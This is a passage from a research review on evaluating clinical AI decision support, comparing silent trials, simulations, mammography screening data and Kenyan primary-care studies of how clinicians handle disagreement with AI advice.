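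Clinicians' discomfort with AI advice shows that a conflict has occurred, but not who is right. Lawton and colleagues warn of "algorithmic deference," in which clinicians follow advice they think is inferior, partly to protect themselves legally. As an example, they quote a diabetes specialist who felt under pressure to start insulin and would otherwise have continued with lifestyle changes. But in this case the AI agreed with clinical guidance, so by the project's own standard the pressure was toward the right treatment. The same case bewildered another specialist, who lost confidence for the rest of the consultation.

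Preferences may also be a poor guide to which format works best. In the randomized sepsis experiment, a single recommendation led to better decisions than a list of options to avoid. The white paper reports how clinicians felt about conflicting advice, not how often they gave in to it. The project was also too small to compare the arrangements, because its 63 consultations (three for each of 21 clinicians) were spread over 36 combinations of case and arrangement.

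The actors said little about disagreement, mainly because few of them knew about it. Clinicians did not mention the AI in 41 of the 53 consultations with actors, though that count seems to include some in which there was no AI to mention. Most actors did not mind the omission, but one wondered what else the clinician had left out. Across all the arrangements, actors held the clinician responsible for any harm more often than the AI. One of the patient representatives who advised the project said that if a machine contradicted the doctor, "I'm going to lose confidence all round."

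Clinicians seemed to expect this. One obstetrician deliberately did not tell the patient that the computer had suggested a vaginal birth. A diabetes specialist had a harder problem because the patient had already talked to the AI, which had recommended insulin against the guidance. The specialist felt that the decision had already been made and that reversing it meant "backpedal[ing]." A vignette that shows the AI's advice only to the clinician would miss this kind of conflict.

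### Real patients, with no effect on their care

The heart-pump clinicians would not discuss a model until it had worked on real patients, including their own. Silent mode can meet that demand. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* defines it as testing a model on new patients in the setting where the hospital intends to use it, without affecting the patients' care.

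A silent test can reveal that a model fails on new patients. In *The silent trial*, researchers tested a model that detects kidney blockages in infants. It had scored 0.90 on the original data but scored only 0.50 on new patients, which is no better than guessing. The infants' ages, the side of the blocked kidney and the image format had all changed. After the researchers corrected for this, the model scored between 0.85 and 0.91 on two new sets of patients. If they had gone straight to vignettes, they could have told clinicians in good faith that the model was accurate, and then counted every rejection of its advice as underreliance.

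Tests that hide a tool's output from clinicians cannot show how it influences them. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes a British evaluation in which researchers hid the software's findings from radiologists and reviewed them later. They point out that this removed any risk of automation bias, which is good for patients but meant the evaluation could not measure that bias.

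A silent test can still show how much is at stake when the tool and the clinicians disagree. Suppose a diagnostic tool runs silently on 1,000 patients and differs from the doctors on 80 of them, and later tests show that the tool was right about 50 and the doctors about 30. If the doctors had seen the output, the result would have depended on how they responded:

| How doctors respond to the 80 conflicts | Change in correct diagnoses |
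|---|---|
| Follow the tool only when it is right | 50 more |
| Always follow it | 20 more |
| Never follow it | No change |
| Follow it only when it is wrong | 30 fewer |

Researchers could then use those 80 patients in vignettes or simulations, so that the errors would be realistic instead of planted. The method works less well for treatment advice, because if the tool would have recommended more fluid than the doctor gave, the record shows only what happened with the smaller amount.

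Hospitals can also show clinicians an AI system's output for their own former patients. This puts nobody at risk, and the clinicians know the patients. But they also know what happened to them, which makes it hard to judge whether a prediction would have changed their minds.

The Nigerian study by Abaluck and colleagues came closest to live care. The AI commented on health workers' plans, but those plans had no effect on the patients' treatment. The method is expensive because someone else has to provide the care, and the health workers may have accepted advice more readily because their plans would not be used. A heart-pump team could do something similar by looking at the chart only after choosing a treatment. But if the chart convinced the team that its plan was wrong, ignoring the chart would be unethical, so the hospital would need a rule for that situation before starting.

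### The first live use

*A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research‐Part 4* places silent evaluation second among several stages and notes that it typically qualifies for faster ethics review in the United States. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) reports that silent trials vary widely in how they are run and how they measure success, and that researchers lack clear guidelines.

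Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues (2022), in *Reporting guideline for the early stage clinical evaluation of decision support*, introduced DECIDE-AI, a guideline for what researchers should report when they first try a tool on a small scale in live care. They developed it by surveying experts in two rounds. They argue that a tool's effect depends on how it interacts with its users and their workplace, so developers should move in steps from testing accuracy in the laboratory to clinical use. A small live study lets researchers check how well the tool performs, whether it is safe and how people use it before a large trial. No later version seems to have replaced the guideline.

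The DECIDE-AI guideline leaves out some of what a study of conflicting advice would need. According to *New Reporting Guidelines for Healthcare AIs Released*, the experts excluded users' trust because there is no accepted way to measure it. They also disagreed about whether researchers should modify a tool during the evaluation, which can improve the design but makes the results harder to interpret. Because the guideline covers live use, it doesn't set standards for earlier tests.

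These tests differ roughly as follows:

| Test | Cost | Realism | Control over the case and the advice | Can show how clinicians respond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written case | Low | Low | High | Yes, on paper |
| Simulated ward | High | Medium | High | Yes |
| Actor as patient | High | Medium, with a patient who has wishes | Fairly high | Yes |
| Own patients, someone else treats | High | High, except for consequences | Low for the case, medium for the advice | Yes |
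| Silent mode | Medium | High for the tool | Low | No |
| Small live study | High | Full | Low | Yes |

### Whether realism changes the response

The case for simulated wards assumes that clinicians respond to AI advice there more as they would in practice than they do to written cases. The researchers at Imperial describe their simulation as much closer to practice than a vignette, which is true of the surroundings. But neither they nor Lawton and colleagues gave a comparison group the same cases and advice on paper, so neither study shows that the added realism changed responses.

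Lawton and colleagues compare their results with an Alan Turing Institute survey of 929 doctors, in which 54% felt confident about ignoring AI recommendations they disagreed with. They found much more confusion and distress in their own consultations. This could mean that disagreement is harder to face than to imagine, but the survey asked a general question, and the consultations included cases designed to provoke conflict. Both results could also be true of the same doctors, since a doctor can be upset by a recommendation and still ignore it.

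Studies without AI suggest that some kinds of realism matter more than others. Practitioners in Myanmar checked a real child's breathing far more often than a doll's, so a physical model of a patient doesn't necessarily prompt a normal examination. In India, what an actor playing a patient asked for affected whether providers prescribed antibiotics. An actor may therefore add more than a mannequin when a decision depends on the patient's wishes.

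Researchers could test the assumption by randomly assigning physicians to see the same patients and the same AI advice either on paper or in a simulation. The test would need many more people than these studies recruited. If physicians stopped 83% of unsafe recommendations in the simulation and 70% on paper, researchers would need about 160 decisions on unsafe recommendations in each setting to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At two such decisions per physician, the test would need about 160 physicians, more than four times as many as took part at Imperial, and half of them would have to come to a simulation center in person.

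## Records and trials of tools in use

When a clinic uses a tool in routine care, the software can log each time its output contradicts a clinician, what the clinician does next and sometimes what happens to the patient. These records avoid most of the objections to written cases because the patients are real and the decisions affect them. But many of the records don't include the clinician's judgment before the advice appeared, which a vignette study can easily collect.

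### Mammograms that a radiologist had called normal

The German PRAIM study did record that judgment. In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (2025), Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues analyzed the mammograms of 461,818 women screened at 12 sites between July 2021 and February 2023. In Germany two radiologists read each woman's images independently. If either finds them suspicious, a conference of radiologists decides whether to recall her for more tests.

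For each examination, the radiologists could choose whether to use a viewer with AI support. Its "safety net" operated only after the radiologist had made a decision. If the radiologist called the images unsuspicious but the software rated them highly suspicious, an alert marked the suspicious area and the radiologist had to accept or reject the suggestion. A before-and-after experiment follows the same order, but here the second answer came seconds or minutes after the first and determined what happened to the woman.

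At least one radiologist used the viewer for 260,739 women. The software rated 3,959 of their examinations highly suspicious but showed the alert for only 2,233, presumably because the radiologist had already marked the others as suspicious. Radiologists accepted 1,077 of the alerts (48%). Of the women whose alerts were accepted, 541 were recalled and 204 had cancer.

The opposite conflict also occurred. The software tagged more than half of all examinations as normal, and radiologists sent some of these to a conference anyway:

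| | Alert on a scan the radiologist had called normal | Scan the AI had tagged as normal |
|---|---|---|
| What radiologists did | Accepted 1,077 of 2,233 alerts | Sent 8,032 of 154,891 to a conference |
| Women recalled | 541 | 1,905 |
| Cancers found | 204 | 20 |
| Recalls per cancer | 2.7 | 95 |

Radiologists who accepted an alert found far more cancer per recall than those who went against a normal tag. But some of the second group may never have seen the tag. For 59% of the women in the AI group, only one of the two radiologists used the viewer, so the one who disagreed with the tag may have been the one not using the viewer.

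The 204 cancers make up 12% of those found in the AI group, but the alerts may not have led to all of them. The other radiologist may have flagged some of the same women. A radiologist asked to look again might also find a missed cancer without AI, and PRAIM had no group that looked twice without it. After adjusting for differences between the groups, Eisemann and colleagues estimated that the AI group's detection rate was higher by one cancer per 1,000 women (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 1.7). The 204 cancers come to 0.8 per 1,000, so the alerts could account for most of the gain, but the interval is too wide to tell.

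The normal tag may have led radiologists to miss some cancers. They sent 5.2% of the tagged scans to a conference in the AI group and 5.1% in the control group, where neither radiologist submitted a reading through the AI viewer, so the tag hardly changed how often they objected. But they found 13 cancers per 100,000 tagged scans in the AI group and 23 in the control group. Readers in the AI group may have looked less carefully at scans tagged normal, on which they spent a median of 16 seconds, compared with 30 seconds on scans with no tag or alert. The cancer rates are based on only 20 and 25 cancers, though, and chance alone would produce a gap this large about 6% of the time. Radiologists also chose when to use the viewer, and their choices differed between normal and other scans, so the women in the two groups may not have been alike.

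### Red alerts in Nairobi

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma instead of a medical degree, see most of the patients. Since 2024 the clinics have used AI Consult, which sends the officer's notes to OpenAI's GPT-4o during the visit and returns comments. Three studies cover successive stages of its use:

| Period | How the advice appeared | What clinicians did |
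|---|---|---|
| July to September 2024 | After the clinician clicked a button | Used it in 46.8% of visits, and changed nothing in 62% of the uses that researchers reviewed |
| January to April 2025 | Automatically, with coaching from March | Reduced the share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert from 35–40% to 20% |
| April to July 2025 | Automatically, with no added incentives | Followed red alerts fully in 19.5% of reviewed cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2% |

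The 2024 figures come from *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), in which Kenyan physicians reviewed 1,469 visits where clinicians had consulted the tool. Clinicians usually left their notes unchanged. In 362 visits, the tool gave helpful advice but clinicians kept a plan that reviewers considered risky.

The same study reports that clinicians followed 58% of the harmful recommendations but only 22% of the beneficial ones. The two percentages measure different things, so together they don't establish that clinicians relied on the tool both too much and too little. In 547 visits the clinician's own notes contained a risk, and the advice removed or reduced it in 22% of them, which required the clinician to change something. The tool gave harmful advice in 115 visits, and the final notes reflected that advice in 67 of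 them (58%). When the researchers later audited the 37 most serious of the 115, they found that most were omissions, such as endorsing a wrong treatment the clinician had already written down. In those cases the clinician "followed" the AI by changing nothing and there was no conflict, which makes the 58% hard to compare with the similar rates at which participants accept wrong advice in written cases.

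Penda then rebuilt the tool. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes the new version, which runs whenever a clinician finishes an important part of the record, such as the diagnosis or the medications. It shows a green, yellow or red signal. Green means no concerns, and yellow means there is a comment the clinician may open. Red opens a window that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing, but the clinician can still keep the original plan. Penda randomly gave the tool to half of the clinicians at each clinic. For the other half, it ran in "shadow mode", which logged the alerts without showing them. The study covered 39,849 visits. OpenAI funded it, and several of the researchers worked there.

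Penda's main measure of response was the share of visits "left in red," meaning that the last check of at least one part of the record was red. In the first month this share was about the same in both groups, although only one group could see the alerts. Penda's managers judged the alerts mostly sound and started coaching. Colleagues at each clinic explained how they used the tool, and managers discussed real cases in which an alert had improved care. Each clinician also received their own left-in-red rate and a ranking against their peers, which surprised many of them.

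| | Clinicians with the tool, at the start | Clinicians with the tool, at the end | Clinicians without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| First check red | 45% | 35% | 45–50% throughout |
| Last check red | 35–40% | 20% | 35–40% at the start, then 40% |

The last column shows why silent mode is useful. Even among clinicians who saw no alerts, fewer visits ended in red than began in red, presumably because the clinicians were still filling in the record when the first check ran. Without that group, a researcher would have credited all such changes to the advice.

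The first row suggests that clinicians learned. By the end of the study, those with the tool were triggering fewer red alerts, so they had fewer conflicts to respond to. A vignette study that lasts an hour cannot detect this. A live study that counts only responses to alerts can also miss it, because clinicians who have learned to avoid an alert no longer trigger it.

Coaching probably helped, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence for the tool. Independent physicians who rated the notes found 12.7% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the tool during the coaching period (confidence interval 6.8% to 18.3%), compared with 4.3% fewer in the first month (−3.0% to 11.1%). These intervals overlap. Penda also coached all the clinicians who had the tool over the same period, just after fixing a technical fault that delayed the alerts, so comparing the two periods cannot separate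 the effect of coaching from the effects of faster software or practice.

A lower left-in-red rate is not always better, either. A missing vital sign triggers a red alert, so a clinician can sometimes clear one by writing down a temperature, without changing the treatment. The best tenth of clinicians had brought their rate down to zero by the end. But in the later trial, physicians judged 4.2% of the red alerts unsafe or inappropriate to some degree, so a clinician who cleared every alert would sometimes have been wrong to do so. The clinicians with the highest rates got worse toward the end of the coaching period, and Korom and colleagues suspect that they had stopped paying attention.

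Some obstacles appeared only when clinicians used the tool with real patients. In an early design, the tool checked the plan when the clinician sent the patient to the pharmacy or the laboratory. By then the clinician had often told the patient what would happen next, and was uncomfortable taking it back. A participant reading a vignette has told no patient anything, so would not face this discomfort. Other clinicians wrote their notes after the patient had left to collect the medicine, too late for any advice to matter. Penda moved the checks earlier and coached clinicians to write their notes during the visit.

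### A randomized trial at the same clinics

The trial that followed measured patient outcomes. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026), Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool and analyzed 9,347 patients. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, an unplanned transfer to higher-level care, or harm such as a missed diagnosis.

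Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose clinician had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and clinicians, the estimate favored the tool, with an odds ratio of 0.77, but the 95% interval ran from 0.55 to 1.08. The raw and adjusted figures point in opposite directions partly because the groups were spread unevenly over the clinics, with one clinic supplying 23% of the patients in one group and 9% in the other. Independent physicians gave higher ratings to the notes of clinicians with the tool, including the diagnosis and the treatment plan.

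The trial also gives the most detailed account of how these clinicians responded to a serious disagreement. Physicians reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged the advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 91.8% of them. Clinicians followed at least part of the advice in 76.8% of cases, but the reviewers considered their decisions about it unjustified in 71.6%. Clinicians rejected the advice outright in only 232 cases, so they had taken some or all of it in at least 484 of the 716 cases judged unjustified. The reviewers evidently thought that many had taken too little of it, or the wrong part.

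In the sepsis experiment by Sivaraman and colleagues, partial acceptance often produced a good plan. The Kenyan reviewers judged partial acceptance much less favorably. This may be because the sepsis tool was usually wrong and AI Consult was usually right. It may also be because the reviewers worked from the record and couldn't see the patient as the clinician did.

### Sepsis alerts

TREWS, a system developed at Johns Hopkins University, searches hospital records for patients who may have sepsis. The best-known evaluation, by Adams and colleagues in 2022, covered more than 590,000 patient encounters. According to the review *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine*, in-hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians acted on an alert within three hours than when they left it unaddressed.

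That comparison is between alerts that clinicians chose to act on and alerts they did not. The figure exaggerates the benefit of responding if a well-staffed ward responds faster and also loses fewer patients for other reasons. It understates the benefit if clinicians respond fastest to the patients who look sickest. Statistical adjustment can reduce these problems, but only for differences the hospital recorded.

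It is also unclear how many of the alerts conflicted with the doctor's judgment. An alert does not conflict with that judgment if the doctor already suspects sepsis. The commentary *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that another widely used program, the Epic Sepsis Model, identified high-risk patients in 87% of cases, but in 63% when researchers used only data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and in 53% when they used only data from before anyone ordered a blood culture. Much of the program's apparent performance came from data that reflected the clinicians' own suspicions.

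Staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13% of the Epic alerts in 2023. The review of intensive care reports that 12% of the model's alerts were correct in an independent validation. Staff who ignored most of these alerts were not being careless, though they would also have ignored some correct ones. The two percentages don't show whether the correct alerts were among those that staff acknowledged.

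Clinicians' reactions to an alert system could also depend on their experience with it and with earlier alerts. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* reports interviews with 20 users of TREWS, which had been running in the hospital's emergency department for 11 months at the time. Before TREWS, the hospital had used a simpler alert that popped up whenever a patient met a short list of criteria.

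### Advice that nobody opens

Participants in most vignette studies have to read the AI advice, whereas clinicians on a ward can often leave the tool closed. Yesil (2026), in *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress*, summarizes a four-week trial of SHAKED, a system of several language models, in a busy emergency department. The trial included 1,138 patients across one unit that had the tool and a parallel unit that did not. Reviewers considered 99 of 100 sampled outputs appropriate, but physicians' use of the tool fell from 68% to 30% over the study. Patients stayed an average of 4.9 hours in both units.

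Use also fell within each shift. Every additional hour on duty multiplied the odds that a physician would open the tool by 0.72. Suppose a physician starts the day with a two-in-three chance of opening it, which is odds of 2:1:

| Hours into the shift | Odds of opening the tool | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 67% |
| 4 | 2 × 0.72⁴ = 0.54 | 35% |
| 8 | 2 × 0.72⁸ = 0.14 | 13% |

Yesil plausibly attributes the decline to fatigue, but other things also change with hours on duty, such as how full the department is. The odds of using the tool were about three times as high for radiology consultations, so the physicians did not simply lose interest.

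The trial records no conflict for most patients, because a physician who doesn't open the tool never learns whether it disagrees. If a vignette study finds that reading the advice raises the share of correct decisions by 20 points, and physicians open the tool for 68% of patients, the average gain on the ward is 0.68 × 20 = 13.6 points. If they open it for 30%, the gain is 6 points. This assumes that the advice would be equally useful for patients whose physicians don't open the tool. If physicians open it mainly when they are unsure, the real gain would be larger.

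Use can rise over time, as it did over three months at Penda's clinics in 2024, where clinicians also had to click a button. It started below 54% at every clinic and reached 81% at the clinic with the highest use. Yesil Science's *Clinicians reject AI tool despite lower burnout* (2026) describes a trial in which use fell. The software summarized patients' charts, and the clinicians who had it interacted with 21.5% of the summaries in the first month and 10.5% in the third, although it reduced their reported workload. Summaries don't tell a doctor what to do, so this is evidence about ignoring software in general rather than resisting advice.

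Penda's solution was to run the tool automatically and require clinicians to acknowledge the most serious alerts. This ensures that alerts appear on the screen, but clinicians can still close them without reading them.

### Why a log cannot explain an override

Korom and colleagues list three possible reasons for a visit left in red: the clinician did not see the alert, saw it without reading it, or read it and decided against it. All three look the same in the log, but they call for different remedies. A louder alert might help clinicians who missed the alert, but it would only annoy those who had a good reason to reject the advice.

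Penda's records contain examples of good reasons to override the tool. In 2024 it read the abbreviation "FGC" as female genital circumcision, when the clinician had meant "fair general condition." It also flagged a blood oxygen level of 95% as abnormal, though that level is unremarkable in Nairobi, about 1,800 meters above sea level. A count of overrides would not distinguish a clinician who ignored such a comment from one who was too tired to read a correct warning. Information from the bedside is even harder to recover, because a clinician who overrides an alert after looking at the patient may write nothing down.

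Hospitals could ask clinicians to explain each override, but that can change what they report. In Abaluck's study in Nigeria, health workers had to document any error they reported in the language model's advice. They reported errors in 0.5% of visits, yet 56% of them said in a final survey that the model sometimes made errors. Abaluck and colleagues think the paperwork may explain the low reporting rate. Clinicians who have to justify every rejection might also find it easier to accept the advice.

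Logs usually lack the clinician's first judgment as well. For the 2024 study at Penda, Agweyu and colleagues compared the notes from before and after the advice, but they point out that a clinician may already have had an unwritten plan. If a clinician writes only the symptoms, consults the tool and then adds the obvious treatment, the AI appears to have prompted it. PRAIM avoided this by making the radiologist decide first. But a radiologist who knows that a safety net exists may make the first decision less carefully, which would raise the number of useful alerts without improving care.

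Experts who judge overrides afterwards rely on the same records. In the study by Korom and colleagues, two physicians who rated the same visit often disagreed about whether it contained an error, with kappas between 0.22 and 0.29. Since they did not know which clinicians had the tool, such disagreement probably shrank the measured benefit. A tendency to prefer notes that read like a language model's would increase the measured benefit. Ratings by two of OpenAI's models showed reductions in treatment errors of 21.5% and 19.1%, compared with 12.7% in the physicians' ratings.

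The physicians' ratings also help in judging the overrides. Where the final check of the treatment was red, 68% of visits contained a treatment error, compared with 34% where it was green. Red alerts about treatment were therefore informative, and ignoring them was often a mistake. For the choice of tests, the error rates were 29% for red and 31% for green, so clinicians who ignored a red alert about tests did no worse than those who never received one.

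### Outcomes that nobody sees

Records of a tool in use also do not show what would have happened if the clinician had chosen the rejected option. Radiologists in PRAIM rejected 1,156 alerts. Unless the other radiologist objected, the woman was not recalled and had no biopsy. The radiologists may have been right every time, but if 2% of the women had cancer, the alert was right about 23 of them. Screening records cannot show which is true until any missed cancers appear, perhaps years later. Acceptance is easier to check because a recalled woman has further tests, so a study of accepted alerts will tend to reveal more about the AI's successes than about the radiologists' mistakes.

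Waiting to see the outcome does not show whether a treatment decision was right. If a clinical officer prescribes an antibiotic despite a warning against it and the child recovers, the child might have recovered just as well without the drug.

Randomization deals with this, but randomized trials usually measure something else. The Penda trial compared clinicians with and without the whole tool. Its result combines their responses to alerts, what they learned from earlier alerts, any reassurance they drew from a green mark and any time they lost, so it cannot show whether clinicians handled disagreement well. Such a trial is also poor at detecting a benefit. If 40% of visits begin with a red alert, as in the earlier rollout, and clinicians act on 77% of these, as in the trial, they change about 308 plans per 1,000 visits. The trial's best estimate was five fewer treatment failures per 1,000,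 or roughly one avoided for every 60 changed plans, even if the alerts caused the whole reduction. Agweyu and colleagues planned the trial to detect a halving of the failure rate, from 2% to 1%, and say that a study of rarer events, such as deaths and hospital admissions, would need more than 100,000 patients.

The trial started at the same clinics four days after the earlier rollout ended, so some officers in the control group may have already used the tool for the previous 11 weeks. If they had learned from it, the trial would understate the tool's effect on clinicians who had never seen it.

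Researchers can better measure how clinicians respond to disagreement by comparing only the visits that triggered an alert, whether or not the clinician saw it. Korom and colleagues found that in visits with a red alert about the diagnosis, clinicians with the tool made 31.5% fewer diagnostic errors than those without it, compared with 16.0% fewer across all visits. This comparison is imperfect because clinicians with the tool had learned to avoid some alerts, so the ones they still triggered may have come from harder cases. The same comparison would be possible in PRAIM, whose software logged 3,140 highly suspicious scans in the control group, where radiologists saw no alert.

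A cleaner test would randomize the alerts themselves. When the software found a conflict, it would show or hide the alert at random, and researchers would compare the patients in the two groups. Each clinician would have patients in both groups, so differences between clinicians would matter less. Such a test is hard to justify for warnings that a hospital already believes to be correct, since some patients would be denied them. It would be easier to justify for Penda's yellow comments, which clinicians are free to leave unopened.

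### The same advice on paper and in practice

None of these studies showed clinicians the same tool's advice both in vignettes and in live care. The closest Kenyan study, *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes* (Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues, 2026), compared how five language models and Kenyan clinicians answered 507 written scenarios. It tested what the models know, not how clinicians respond to them, and did not include GPT-4o, the model AI Consult uses.

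Penda's logs would make such a comparison possible. Researchers could take several hundred visits that ended in a red alert, remove the identifying details, and show clinical officers each record up to the point where the alert appeared. The officers would write a plan, see the original alert, and answer again. Each officer would receive a mix of their own and their colleagues' past visits, as in the study of French obstetricians, and the researchers would compare the answers with what the officers had done in the clinic. If officers accepted the advice in 80% of the written cases but in 50% of the same visits in the clinic, differences in patients or advice could not explain the gap.

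It could still come from the officers' added experience, since another year of using the tool may change how much they trust it. Researchers could check that by including both recent and older visits. They would also have to choose visits in which the alert reached the officer in time, because otherwise a delay caused by a slow connection would look like skepticism about the alert.
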